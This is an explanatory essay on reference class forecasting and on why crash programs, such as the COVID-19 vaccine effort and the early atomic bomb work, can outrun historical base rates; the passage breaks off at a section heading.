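# When base rates fail against concentrated engineering efforts and crash programs

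## What are base-rate forecasts and crash programs?

To estimate how long a project will take, a forecaster can study its plan or look up how long similar projects took. Researchers on planning and judgment mostly recommend starting with the similar projects, because plans tend to be too optimistic. Drug makers, however, produced working COVID-19 vaccines in under a year, when earlier vaccines had usually taken many years. People often cite the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the human genome sequence as other cases where a concentrated, well-funded effort did better than the historical record suggested. People disagree about how well each example holds up and what forecasters should learn from them.

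The best-known argument for relying on the historical record comes from a failed textbook project. In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls that after a year of Friday-afternoon meetings, the team had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters and had taught a few trial lessons. He then asked everyone to write down privately how long the team would need to submit a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

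One member, Seymour Fox, was an expert on curriculum development and knew the history of several similar teams. Kahneman asked how those teams had fared after reaching the same point. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. Fox's own written estimate had been among the optimistic ones, and he had not connected what he knew about other teams with his forecast for this one until Kahneman asked. The team debated for a few minutes and carried on. It finished the book eight years later, but the ministry had lost interest by then and the book went unused.

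Fox's other teams formed a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in that set. Here, 40 percent of the teams failed, and the rest took seven to ten years to finish. The outside view is a forecast made from the reference class, without the details of the case at hand. The inside view is a forecast made from the case's own plan, parts and obstacles, as the team's written estimates were.

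Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the eight years a fluke and says it should not count as evidence for the outside view. He is surely right, since it was one project and Fox was working from memory.

### How reference class forecasting works

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky set out the reasoning soon afterwards in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They observed that a building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out, the weather holds, and so on. Each mishap is unlikely, but many are possible. If ten independent mishaps each have a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 65 percent. People are bad at judging this combined probability, and a planner who adds a few months of slack usually adds too little. The durations of finished projects already include the delays from such mishaps, so a forecaster who starts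 from those durations does not have to imagine what will go wrong.

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later turned the idea into a three-step procedure for public projects, which he describes in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006). First, the forecaster identifies a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. Second, the forecaster works out the distribution of outcomes in that class, which takes credible data on enough projects. Third, the forecaster compares the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

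That last comparison lets some inside knowledge back in, and Kahneman and Tversky had a formula for how much:

estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between the forecaster's past predictions and what happened. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and similar books average 4,000. If the publisher can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 percent of the time, r is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected estimate is then 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. A publisher with no such skill has an r of zero and should forecast 4,000 for every book.

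Promoters who compete for public money have reason to understate costs on purpose. Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view corrects for this as well as for optimism, because it relies on the results of finished projects, though a promoter can still bias the choice of reference class. British officials adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004, and its first recorded use was on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had put the capital cost at about £320 million, including an allowance for overruns. Reviewers applied the overruns of past rail projects to the promoters' base cost and estimated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80 percent chance.

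There is also some experimental support. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes a study in which psychology students gave "realistic" predictions of when they would finish their theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted. In another study, which Flyvbjerg reports, new college students expected on average to do better than 84 percent of their peers. A second group first answered questions about their own entrance scores and those of their peers, and its average expectation was 20 percent lower, though still too high. These results are good evidence that the inside view is too optimistic, but weaker evidence for the full procedure, which Kahneman and Tversky offered in 1977 as a suggestion that nobody had yet systematically evaluated.

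Advocates of the outside view also concede limits that matter a great deal for crash programs. Flyvbjerg writes that it may miss extreme outcomes that lie outside all historical precedent, and that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky went further, saying that some questions, such as when an effective cure for leukemia will be found, have almost no useful base rate.

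They defended the method's caution by arguing that a forecaster who is willing to predict exceptional outcomes will get a few of them right but will also wrongly call many ordinary cases exceptional, which in most situations does more harm than good. This defence seems sound across all of a forecaster's predictions, but it is less helpful to someone who has specific reasons to think that one project is unlike its predecessors.

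### What counts as a crash program

A crash program is an urgent effort to reach a single technical goal, with spending well above the normal level and a willingness to waste money if doing so saves time. The willingness to waste money is the most important part of this definition.

The Office of Scientific Research and Development, which organized American military research in the Second World War, is a clear example. In *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat (2021) describe how the agency chose contractors for quick results over low cost, and often funded several approaches at once when nobody knew which would work. For instance, it supported a large effort to make synthetic penicillin alongside a separate effort to scale up production of the natural kind. Gross and Sampat argue that overspending on research in an emergency usually does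 far less harm than underspending, so it makes sense to fund rival methods that would look like duplication in peacetime, and even to build factories for a product that may never work. In a later paper on the same agency, they single out urgency as the most important feature of crisis problems.

A crash program can use money to save time by trying several approaches at once. Suppose there are three ways to purify a material, each takes two years to try, and only one works. An ordinary program tries them in turn and may need six years. A program that tries all three at once needs two years, but it costs three times as much per year and discards two-thirds of the work. Extra money helps less with a serial bottleneck, a step that must wait for an earlier one and that money cannot shorten. If the material in each trial needs two years to settle, no budget can produce an answer in one year.

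A project can be enormous without being a crash program. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors say large infrastructure usually takes 10 to 15 years from first planning to opening, and one of their examples is the Sydney Opera House. The state premier, Joe Cahill, rushed to start construction in 1959, before the drawings or the funding were complete, for electoral reasons and so that no successor could cancel it. The building opened in 1973, ten years late, even though spending had risen from 7 million Australian dollars to 102 million.

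The definition doesn't require success either. People who want a concentrated push on a problem tend to cite the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) compares both with American energy research of the 1970s, which also responded to a crisis but which observers have generally judged less successful. Studying only the famous successes is selection on the outcome, which means drawing lessons from cases chosen because they succeeded. Gross and Sampat include among their unanswered questions whether there are failed crisis programs to learn from.

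### Why a change of effort can break a base rate

Every base-rate forecast assumes that the new case resembles the old ones in whatever drives the result. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, gives the example of a student who has repeatedly handed in assignments a day before the deadline. The student will probably do so again, because each new assignment is like a ball drawn from the same barrel as the earlier ones. Such a forecast is reliable only if the same sort of causes are at work each time and the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other.

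Yudkowsky's earlier dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*, argues the point with an engineering example. Very few of the possible arrangements of metal and fuel will land on the Moon, so the engineers who first managed it must have known in advance which designs would work. They couldn't have learned this from statistics on past Moon landings, because there were none. They took the inside view, and it succeeded because they understood the parts precisely. The other speaker in the dialogue fairly replies that if engineers may claim their case is special, every software manager with a late project will do so too. Yudkowsky answers that detailed calculations should be trusted only when such calculations have a record of accurate predictions, which engineers have and software managers mostly lack. Many projects fall in between, with some parts well understood and others guesswork.

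A crash program can make a base rate less reliable because it changes the level of effort, while the laws of nature and the technical problem stay the same. Fox's figures described teams with resources roughly like those of Kahneman's group, which met on Friday afternoons. Suppose the ministry had instead declared an emergency, hired thirty full-time writers, and paid two teams to draft rival versions. Seven to ten years would then have been a poor guide, because more staff and money can reduce many of the delays behind that figure. They would not have removed all of them. Kahneman's list of what held his own team up includes divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies, and a larger team would probably have had more divorces and illnesses. The 40 percent failure rate also might not have fallen along with the duration. How fast projects finish and how often they finish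 are separate base rates, and extra effort may change one much more than the other.

A base rate taken from ordinary projects gives a conditional forecast, which holds only if the level of effort is normal. Forecasters rarely state this condition. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that experts similarly tend to assume normal operating conditions without saying so, then protest that their forecasts no longer apply when a war or depression arrives. They counted this habit as a cause of overconfidence, because a forecast that covers only normal conditions leaves out part of the real uncertainty. For a technical project, that part includes the chance of a sudden, large increase in funding.

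Determination alone does not justify ignoring the record of similar projects. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that judging a project less risky than its reference class can reintroduce optimism into the estimate, unless objective evidence supports the judgment. Such evidence could be a budget that a legislature has already approved or a second factory already under construction, but not a minister's speech.

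### Three ways a forecast can miss

When a project finishes much sooner than forecasters expected, base rates may have failed, or the forecaster may have used the wrong reference class. Applying Fox's figures to thirty full-time writers, for example, would be using the wrong class. People often disagree about which class to use. In an interview reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advised trying several and thinking harder if their forecasts differ.

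A forecaster can also pick the right class and misread it, for example by taking "seven to ten years" from Fox and forgetting the 40 percent who never finished, or by treating seven years as a minimum. The fastest case so far is only a record, which a later project can beat. If ten similar projects have finished and an eleventh comes from the same class, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the quickest, so the new one has about a 9 percent chance of beating all the others, even without extra money or urgency.

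Sometimes an unexpected outcome doesn't mean the forecaster made a mistake. Events given a 10 percent chance should happen about one time in ten, so a single surprise is weak evidence of a bad forecast, while a long run of surprises is stronger evidence. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people give a range they are 98 percent sure of, the truth should fall outside it about 2 percent of the time, but in most studies it did so more than 25 percent of the time. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors find that managers typically blame bad luck when a project goes badly, though the real cause is often self-deception or deliberate distortion. A forecaster who failed to predict a fast success could just as easily make the same excuse.

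Telling these errors apart requires knowing the date the forecaster predicted, the probability they gave it, and the level of effort they assumed. An offhand remark that something "will take years" could reflect any of these errors.

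## Why did forecasts miss the speed of the COVID-19 vaccines?

Several groups published dated forecasts for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, some with probabilities, and American health agencies counted doses almost daily. Researchers had also measured the base rate for vaccines before the pandemic.

*Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified* (Pronker, Weenen and colleagues, 2013) studied 605 experimental vaccines that companies were developing against infectious diseases between 1998 and 2009. The average vaccine took 10.71 years to go from preclinical work, in the laboratory and in animals, to the market. A candidate starting preclinical work had a 6 percent chance of reaching the market. Before it could, it had to go through three phases of human trials, usually with a few dozen volunteers, then a few hundred, then thousands.

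| Stage | All vaccines (years) | Pandemic influenza vaccines (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical work | 1.50 | 1.57 |
| Phase 1 trials | 2.48 | 1.90 |
| Phase 2 trials | 2.86 | 1.50 |
| Phase 3 trials | 2.64 | 2.26 |
| Regulatory review | 1.24 | 1.32 |
| Published total | 10.71 | 8.51 |

The published totals differ slightly from the sums of the stages. Pandemic influenza vaccines also succeeded more often, at 14 percent compared with 7 percent for all vaccines on the same measure. They are in some ways a better reference class for COVID-19, since they too target a respiratory virus that spreads worldwide, and governments often order them in advance. But manufacturers had long experience with influenza vaccines, and nobody had ever brought a vaccine against a human coronavirus to market. Even a forecast based on the influenza figures, counted from January 2020, would have put a vaccine in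 mid-2028.

Individual vaccines varied widely around these averages. Phase 1, for example, took 2.48 years on average, with a standard deviation of 2.12 years. The fastest vaccine on record, for mumps, took four years from the collection of virus samples to a license in 1967, according to *Why a coronavirus vaccine could take way longer than a year* (Akpan, 2020).

### What forecasters expected and what happened

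The US Food and Drug Administration issued its first emergency use authorization for a COVID-19 vaccine, made by Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, on December 11, 2020 (FDA, 2020). An emergency authorization lets doctors use a vaccine in a crisis before the agency fully licenses it.

Distribution followed quickly. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 49,936,450 doses distributed in the United States as of February 1, 2021 (RT Magazine, 2021), and 57,489,675 by the morning of February 4 (Reuters, *57.4 million doses of COVID-19 vaccines distributed, 35.2 million administered*, 2021). Both vaccines then in use required two doses, so the country had distributed enough for 25 million people by the first days of February. By April 19, every state had opened vaccination to everyone aged 16 and over, though some people still had to wait for an appointment, according to All-In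 Predictions (2025), a website that checks predictions made on a podcast. In April, a witness told Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2021) that there would be enough vaccine for every adult by the end of May.

The best-known pessimistic analysis was *How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?* (Thompson, 2020), published in the New York Times on April 30, 2020. Thompson asked vaccine experts how to shorten the usual process. The article's chart gave August 2021 as the "Current Hope" and May 2036 as the "Typical Reality". A month later, Bloomberg Businessweek (2020) published forecasts from Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, people who have forecast accurately in scored tournaments.

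Vaccine specialists made forecasts too. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 28 of them between June 23 and July 5, 2020. *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* (McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu) combined monthly forecasts from small groups of experts and trained forecasters between June and September. *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020), published in October, presented a simulation based on interviews with 16 experts.

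| Forecast | Event | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson, April 30 | A vaccine, on the typical timeline | May 2036 | December 11, 2020 |
| Good Judgment in Bloomberg Businessweek, May 25 | US distribution of enough doses for 25 million people | 9% by March 31, 2021; 34% by September 30, 2021; 63% by March 31, 2022 | February 1–4, 2021 |
| Experts surveyed by Kane and colleagues, June 23 to July 5 | Vaccine available to the general public in the US or Canada | September or October 2021 | April 19, 2021 (US) |
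| McAndrew and colleagues, June 30 | Full or emergency approval in the US or EU | Median of May 2021 | December 11, 2020 |
| McAndrew and colleagues, September | Emergency authorization in the US | Median of January 2021 | December 11, 2020 |
| McDonnell and colleagues, October | Full or conditional approval by a strict regulator, excluding emergency use | 1.7% in 2020; 50% by the end of April 2021 | December 21, 2020 (EU) |

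The historical base rate was off by about a decade, while most forecasters of a COVID-19 vaccine were off by months. By the summer of 2020, they had already cut most of the usual development time from their estimates, but they should have cut more.

The May 2036 date assumed that everyone would work in the usual way. Thompson spent most of the article on possible shortcuts and mentioned that health workers might get a vaccine under emergency rules before the end of the year. The article was still gloomy overall, warning that a vaccine "probably won't arrive any time soon", and Robert van Exan, an industry veteran, called even 2021 or 2022 very optimistic.

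Good Judgment's 9 percent was a large departure from the base rate, since no vaccine had ever taken less than four years to develop. The forecasters probably counted emergency authorization as approval, although the question referred to "FDA-approved" vaccines and, strictly, an authorization is not an approval. On a later question with the same wording, about doses for 100 million people, Good Judgment put 74 percent on February or March 2021, which made sense only if emergency authorization counted.

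Saloni Dattani, a psychiatric genetics student, reports in UnHerd (2020) that the superforecasters put the chance of large-scale distribution by April 2021 at 70 percent in September and 98 percent in December. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 70 percent of those that reach 70 percent should come true. At most 9 ÷ 70, or about 13 percent, of 9 percent forecasts should therefore ever rise to 70 percent. This rise came before any large trial had produced results, so the vaccines' later success in those trials cannot explain it. The forecasters had probably been too pessimistic in May about how fast companies could run trials and build up supply.

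The experts surveyed by Kane and colleagues predicted that a vaccine would be available to the public about five months later than it was. They also gave a 40 percent chance that the first large trial in the US or Canada would fail to show that the vaccine worked. On public availability, the experts were no more accurate than the roughly 2,000 members of the public who answered the same questions. The public's median answers were August 2021 for the US and September 2021 for Canada.

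The forecasters in McAndrew and colleagues' study did better than their median suggests. Their 80 percent interval in June, November 2020 to August 2022, included the actual date. They were further off on how well the vaccines would work. In August they expected a vaccine under emergency authorization to prevent about 50 percent of cases, but Pfizer's prevented 95 percent. This underestimate probably affected their date forecasts as well, because a trial needs fewer infections to demonstrate a large effect than a small one.

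McDonnell and colleagues made the worst miss, even though they had the most information. Their simulation gave a 1.7 percent chance that a vaccine would be approved in 2020, counting conditional approvals but not emergency authorizations. The European Union granted Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine a conditional approval on December 21. The simulation used experts' time estimates, which were too long. The experts thought phase 3 would most likely take nine months and the regulator's decision three. Moderna started its phase 3 trial on July 27, and the FDA's advisers were due to consider its vaccine on December 17, less than five months later.

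### Who came closer, and why others were late

Anthony Fauci, who directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, was among those who came closer. In March 2020 he said a usable vaccine would take at least a year to a year and a half, which meant March to September 2021. The first authorization came three months before that range began, and general availability fell inside it. Jacobson (2020), in *The race to create a coronavirus vaccine*, also found experts in April who thought 12 to 18 months or even less was plausible. Peter Hotez, a vaccine researcher at Baylor College of Medicine, told Akpan that such a schedule would be "absolutely unprecedented". It was, but the lack of precedent was a weak reason to rule the schedule out.

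Dattani was closer still, predicting in August that the United States would distribute doses for 25 million people around February 2021. Nearly all the reasons Dattani gives are specific to this case: most patients cleared the virus, so a vaccine could probably train the immune system to do the same; the virus mutated slowly; funding was at a record high; and companies were running trial phases in parallel. This is a good example of a successful inside view. But Dattani wrote about the forecast in December, after Britain had approved the first vaccine, and people whose optimism had proved wrong would have had less reason to write such an article.

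Dattani suspects that most forecasters anchored on peacetime timelines and on statements from experts who were trying to keep expectations low. McAndrew and colleagues similarly suggest that forecasters, with little data to go on, may have relied on the history of vaccines that went through the standard process. Neither explanation has direct evidence, but McDonnell and colleagues' interviews show how the anchoring could happen. They gave their experts historical durations and success rates and asked them to adjust from there, reasoning that people are better at adjusting numbers than at inventing them. This resembles the correction that Kahneman and Tversky recommended, which pulls a forecast toward the class average. That correction works well when the class fits the case, but this class consisted of vaccines that companies had developed at an ordinary pace.

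*Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) had warned that past experience might not give accurate estimates, because the research effort was unprecedented. The warning was correct, but it did not indicate how far to adjust those estimates.

These forecasts all covered the same few months of vaccine development, so they should count as roughly one surprise. If the trials had failed in November, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. The way the companies saved time is stronger evidence that the forecasters used the wrong reference class, since many of the changes were visible by the spring of 2020.

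### The chance that at least one vaccine works

A 6 percent success rate sounds discouraging, and Thompson used a similar figure, that fewer than 10 percent of drugs entering clinical trials win approval. But these are the odds for a single candidate, and by the end of April 2020 researchers were already working on 95 vaccines. If each had an independent 6 percent chance, the chance of at least one success was

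1 − 0.94^95 ≈ 99.7 percent.

The 6 percent base rate was the chance that a single candidate would succeed, so it was a mistake to read it as the chance of getting any COVID-19 vaccine. At that rate, twelve independent candidates would have had a better than even chance of producing at least one vaccine.

The candidates were not fully independent, though. Many targeted the same protein on the surface of the virus, and all relied on the human immune system being able to fight it off. Suppose there was a 30 percent chance that some shared obstacle, such as immunity that fades within weeks, would defeat every candidate. The chance of at least one success then falls to 0.70 × 99.7 percent, or about 70 percent. Even a thousand candidates could not raise it above 70 percent. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether there is a shared obstacle, and the 6 percent base rate does not directly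 estimate that probability.

McDonnell and colleagues did a more detailed version of this calculation. They simulated the more than 200 candidates then in development 30,000 times, and let the success or failure of one vaccine change the odds for others built with the same technology. At least one vaccine won approval by September 2023 in over 99 percent of runs, or in just over 80 percent with more pessimistic inputs. They also found a 79 percent chance that at least one of the six vaccines in Operation Warp Speed, the US government's crash program for COVID-19 vaccines, would succeed.

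The candidates' chances of success were only fairly weakly linked in this simulation. The six Warp Speed vaccines each succeeded in about 24 percent of runs on average. If their outcomes had been fully independent, at least one would have succeeded about 80 percent of the time, almost the same as the simulated figure. McDonnell and colleagues acknowledge that they left out events that could change every vaccine's chances at once, such as a mutation in the virus. They did include a 30 percent chance of a slowdown in all phase 3 trials, but that would mostly affect the date of a success.

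The simple calculation doesn't give a date, because the 6 percent is only the chance that a candidate ever reaches the market. To estimate a date, a forecaster also needs to know how long development takes. With 95 candidates at 6 percent each, about six should succeed, and the date depends on which finishes first. If the durations of the stages vary independently, Pronker and colleagues' standard deviations combine to about 4.4 years around the average of 10.71 years. The fastest of six vaccines drawn from that distribution would typically take five or six years.

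Having many candidates made it likely that at least one vaccine would succeed, and could have brought the first success forward by several years. But producing a vaccine in eleven months also required companies and regulators to shorten the individual projects.

### Where the years went

Human trials take up about eight of the average vaccine's 10.71 years, so most of the time saved had to come from the trials. Months normally pass between phases while researchers study the results and get permission for the next one. In 2020, many companies overlapped the phases. By early September, McDonnell and colleagues counted 39 candidates in human trials, including 11 in phases 1 and 2 at the same time and another 6 in all three. Pronker and colleagues had assumed, reasonably for their period, that phases never overlap, so their average didn't account for this.

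Overlapping trial phases is expensive, because a company may prepare a trial with thousands of volunteers for a vaccine that an earlier phase would have ruled out. It also postpones some failures. The experts consulted by McDonnell and colleagues gave a well-funded COVID-19 vaccine a 67 percent chance of passing phase 2, compared with a historical rate of 20 to 45 percent, but only a 46 percent chance of passing phase 3, compared with 60 to 70 percent historically. They expected weak candidates to get through the early phases and fail in the last one.

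Phase 3 also contains a serial bottleneck. Researchers vaccinate one group, give another a placebo, and wait for people to catch the disease, because they cannot easily infect volunteers on purpose. Suppose a trial needs 150 infections and has 15,000 people in the placebo group. If one in a thousand falls ill each month, the trial needs about ten months, not counting recruitment. If one in a hundred falls ill each month, it needs one month. More money can pay for more volunteers and trial sites, but the trial's length still depends on how fast the disease is spreading.

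COVID-19 was spreading fast, which helped the vaccine trials produce results quickly. Pfizer announced its first results on November 9, according to the timeline in *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*. By contrast, work on vaccines against SARS, a related coronavirus, stalled after the 2002 outbreak because the disease died out before a vaccine could get through its trials. Some of the experts whom McDonnell and colleagues interviewed worried that falling case numbers could slow every COVID-19 trial at once. The trials' speed therefore depended partly on luck, and a forecaster in May 2020 was right to allow for the chance that infection rates would fall.

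Regulators saved time with rolling review, reading the data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. The FDA authorized the Pfizer vaccine three weeks after the companies applied (Mezher 2020, *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use*). The average vaccine in Pronker and colleagues' data spent 1.24 years at this stage. Thompson had written in April that approval was the one step nobody could skip or speed up, and that it would take months even in an emergency.

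Comparing three weeks with 1.24 years is a little unfair, because an emergency authorization is a different decision from a full license. No COVID-19 vaccine had a full FDA license when McAndrew and colleagues published their results in June 2021. In September 2020, their forecasters had expected an emergency authorization in January 2021 but a standard approval only in October 2021. Some of the gap between the base rate and the outcome therefore exists because emergency authorization comes earlier than a full license.

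Manufacturing before approval did little to speed up authorization, but it let people get doses much sooner. Vaccine factories usually take about five years to build, and companies normally wait until they know a vaccine works. In 2020 they started building during the trials. Bill Gates said his foundation would pay for factories for seven vaccines while expecting to use two at most, a deliberate waste typical of a crash program. Pfizer and BioNTech said they could supply up to 50 million doses worldwide by the end of 2020, according to BioPharm International.

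As a result, the United States distributed its 50 millionth dose less than eight weeks after the first authorization. Forecasters had badly underestimated the speed of this stage. McDonnell and colleagues' model implied that the world would not produce 115 million doses before December 2021. By April 30, 2021, more than 140 million people in the United States alone had received at least one dose, according to the CDC count that Good Judgment Open used to settle a forecasting question.

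Companies would have been reluctant to take these risks without guaranteed buyers. By September 2020, ten candidates had received either more than $400 million in outside grants or advance orders for more than 100 million doses. Operation Warp Speed had partnered with six companies, two for each of three vaccine technologies. On December 11, the US government announced that it was buying another 100 million doses from Moderna, whose vaccine the FDA had not yet authorized (AJMC, *FDA Agrees to EUA for COVID-19 Vaccine From Pfizer, BioNTech*, 2020).

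A survey of 93 specialists that same summer suggests why such orders mattered so much. In *Barriers Influencing Vaccine Development Timelines* (Janse, Brouwers and colleagues, 2021), two of the three biggest barriers the specialists identified for vaccines in general were financial: small markets with poor returns, and better returns from other products. The third was that university researchers often cannot take a vaccine beyond the first demonstration that it might work. For COVID-19, the specialists' main concerns were poor knowledge of the virus, the risk of scaling up an unlicensed vaccine, and early results that fall short of what later stages require. These are opinions, but they fit the idea that weak commercial incentives, which governments can change quickly, account for a good part of the usual ten years.

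### What money had not bought in 2020

Some of the speed came from research done years earlier. The virus behind COVID-19 is roughly 80 percent identical to the SARS virus, and both use a spike protein to attach to human cells. Research on SARS and MERS, another coronavirus disease, had therefore already shown developers to target the spike protein, though it had not produced a vaccine for people. Several coronavirus vaccines for animals also existed. McDonnell and colleagues' experts rated the difficulty of a COVID-19 vaccine at 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, easier than average and much easier than an HIV vaccine.

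The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines also relied on messenger RNA, which gives the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein. Developers can design such a vaccine from the virus's genetic sequence alone, without growing the virus. Moderna had a candidate ready for human trials 42 days after scientists released the sequence, compared with an average of a year and a half for preclinical work. But the technology was nearly 30 years old by then, and government funding that began in January 2020 could not have replaced those decades of research.

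This head start was public knowledge in the spring of 2020, but observers disagreed about what it meant. Akpan pointed out that three decades of work on the technology had produced no working vaccine for any human disease, a base rate of zero. Fred Ledley of Bentley University told Thompson that such vaccines were less likely to be approved and needed longer trials. McDonnell and colleagues' experts gave mRNA vaccines a 47 percent chance of success in phase 3, compared with 65 percent for vaccines made from purified viral proteins, an older and better-tested method. The first two COVID-19 vaccines the FDA authorized both used mRNA.

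The doubters had a reasonable argument, because a long run of failures is evidence against a technology. That evidence is weaker when few of the attempts had enough money for a large trial, or when they aimed at much harder targets. Many of the failures Akpan's sources had in mind were HIV vaccines.

Extra money also seems to do more for speed than for the chance of success. Pronker and colleagues found that neither the burden of a disease nor the amount invested in it was associated with a higher success rate. Decades of funded research on HIV had not produced a vaccine. If the new virus had been as hard to vaccinate against as HIV, the same spending in 2020 would probably have brought vaccines to phase 3 trials in record time, only for them to fail there.

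## Was the atomic bomb a failure of forecasting?

Nobody ran a forecasting tournament on the atomic bomb, so historians have to piece together what informed people expected from speeches, letters, committee reports and remembered conversations, few of which contain a date or a probability. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) does this for 1900 to 1939. Expectations changed sharply at the end of that period, after chemists in Berlin found in December 1938 that a uranium atom can split into two large pieces, a process called fission.

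### Expectations before fission

The best-known pessimist was Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time. He addressed the British Association for the Advancement of Science on September 11, 1933, and the New York Times reported him as saying that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account in the journal Nature, omits this condition and calls the hope of power from atoms "the merest moonshine". A third version, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), says that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. All three appeared within a week, so Rutherford certainly said something of the kind, but it is unclear whether he meant it as a forecast or only as a comment on the methods of 1933.

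It was right about those methods. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, which retells a newspaper story about the speech, he reasoned that bombarding atoms used more energy than it released. Rutherford later gave figures. When a proton split a lithium atom, the reaction released about 17 million electron volts of energy, but only about one proton in 100 million split an atom. If each proton carried one million electron volts, the machine used roughly six million times as much energy as it produced.

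Rutherford was also less certain than his famous remark suggests. In a lecture in January 1936, he said that neutrons, particles with no electric charge, opened up "new possibilities" if someone could find a way to produce slow ones in quantity using little energy.

Other scientists disagreed about the prospects for atomic energy. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators in California, said in 1933 that getting energy out of the atom was "purely a matter of marksmanship". Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive chain reactions in a Nobel lecture in 1935, while Niels Bohr said a month or so later that releasing the energy seemed a more remote goal the more physicists learned. Winston Churchill, with help from the physicist Frederick Lindemann, had written in 1931 that the energy certainly existed and that only "the match" was missing, according to the International Churchill Society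 (2022). Hardly anyone gave a date. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, writing in 1924, expected usable atomic energy to come after travel to the Moon, but the bomb came 24 years before the first Moon landing.

Base rates played almost no part in this debate, though Rutherford once came close to using one. In 1922 he reassured a friend that if atoms could disintegrate on a large scale, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". Otto Frisch, one of the physicists who explained fission, recalled reasoning similarly in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, because uranium deposits still existed. In both arguments, the Earth's history counts as a very long run of failures. The arguments are weak because engineers can purify and arrange uranium in ways that rarely occur naturally. In 1972, French scientists discovered one natural case, a chain reaction that had run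 in a uranium deposit in Gabon about two billion years ago.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, took the moonshine remark as a challenge. While walking in London that autumn, he thought of a neutron chain reaction. If an atom that absorbs one neutron releases two, those two can set off two more atoms, which release four neutrons, and so on. The story of the walk comes from Szilard's later recollections, but his patent applications show that he had the idea by the spring of 1934.

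Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He considered beryllium and then indium, but both were wrong. Although he had taken the possibility more seriously than anyone else, he almost gave up on it. On December 21, 1938, he wrote to ask the British Admiralty to withdraw the secret patent he had assigned to it. That same month, the Berlin chemists were finding the reaction he needed. On January 26, 1939, he cabled the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

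Badash and colleagues say fission came as a general surprise because optimists and pessimists alike were thinking about how to make known reactions more efficient. In four decades of experiments, nobody had seen an atom break into large pieces. A forecaster who knew all the published physics in 1937 could not have given a good date for the bomb. Fission was discovered through ordinary basic research, and no crash program was under way that could have explained a fast result.

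### Doubts in 1939

Many physicists changed their minds within days. On January 25, 1939, John Dunning of Columbia University wrote in a laboratory notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" Szilard wrote to a banker about atomic bombs the same day. By May, the New York Times had reported that a small amount of the right kind of uranium might destroy New York City.

Two of the most quoted doubts from that year are known only from later recollections. Around February 1, Szilard proposed keeping the research secret, and Enrico Fermi, who later built the first nuclear reactor, replied "Nuts!" In Szilard's account, published in 1968, Fermi considered a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked what that meant, said ten percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that ten percent is not remote if it means people may die. Fermi soon changed his view. By March, experiments had shown that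 fission releases neutrons, and he temporarily agreed to delay publishing.

Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that spring that making a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country". John Wheeler, who was there, recalled the remark in 1967 and elsewhere gave a different date for it. Bohr's doubt was practical. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that slow neutrons split, and nobody knew how to separate it in quantity. He accepted the physics, and said publicly in April that pure uranium-235 could in theory explode and devastate everything for miles around. His remark to colleagues amounts to a fairly good conditional forecast, since a bomb did need a national effort. His mistake was to assume that no nation would make that effort.

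British advisers were just as doubtful. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought a bomb was impossible. In August 1939, Churchill told the air minister that, according to Lindemann, extracting the useful part of the uranium would take many years.

### How a smaller estimate brought the date closer

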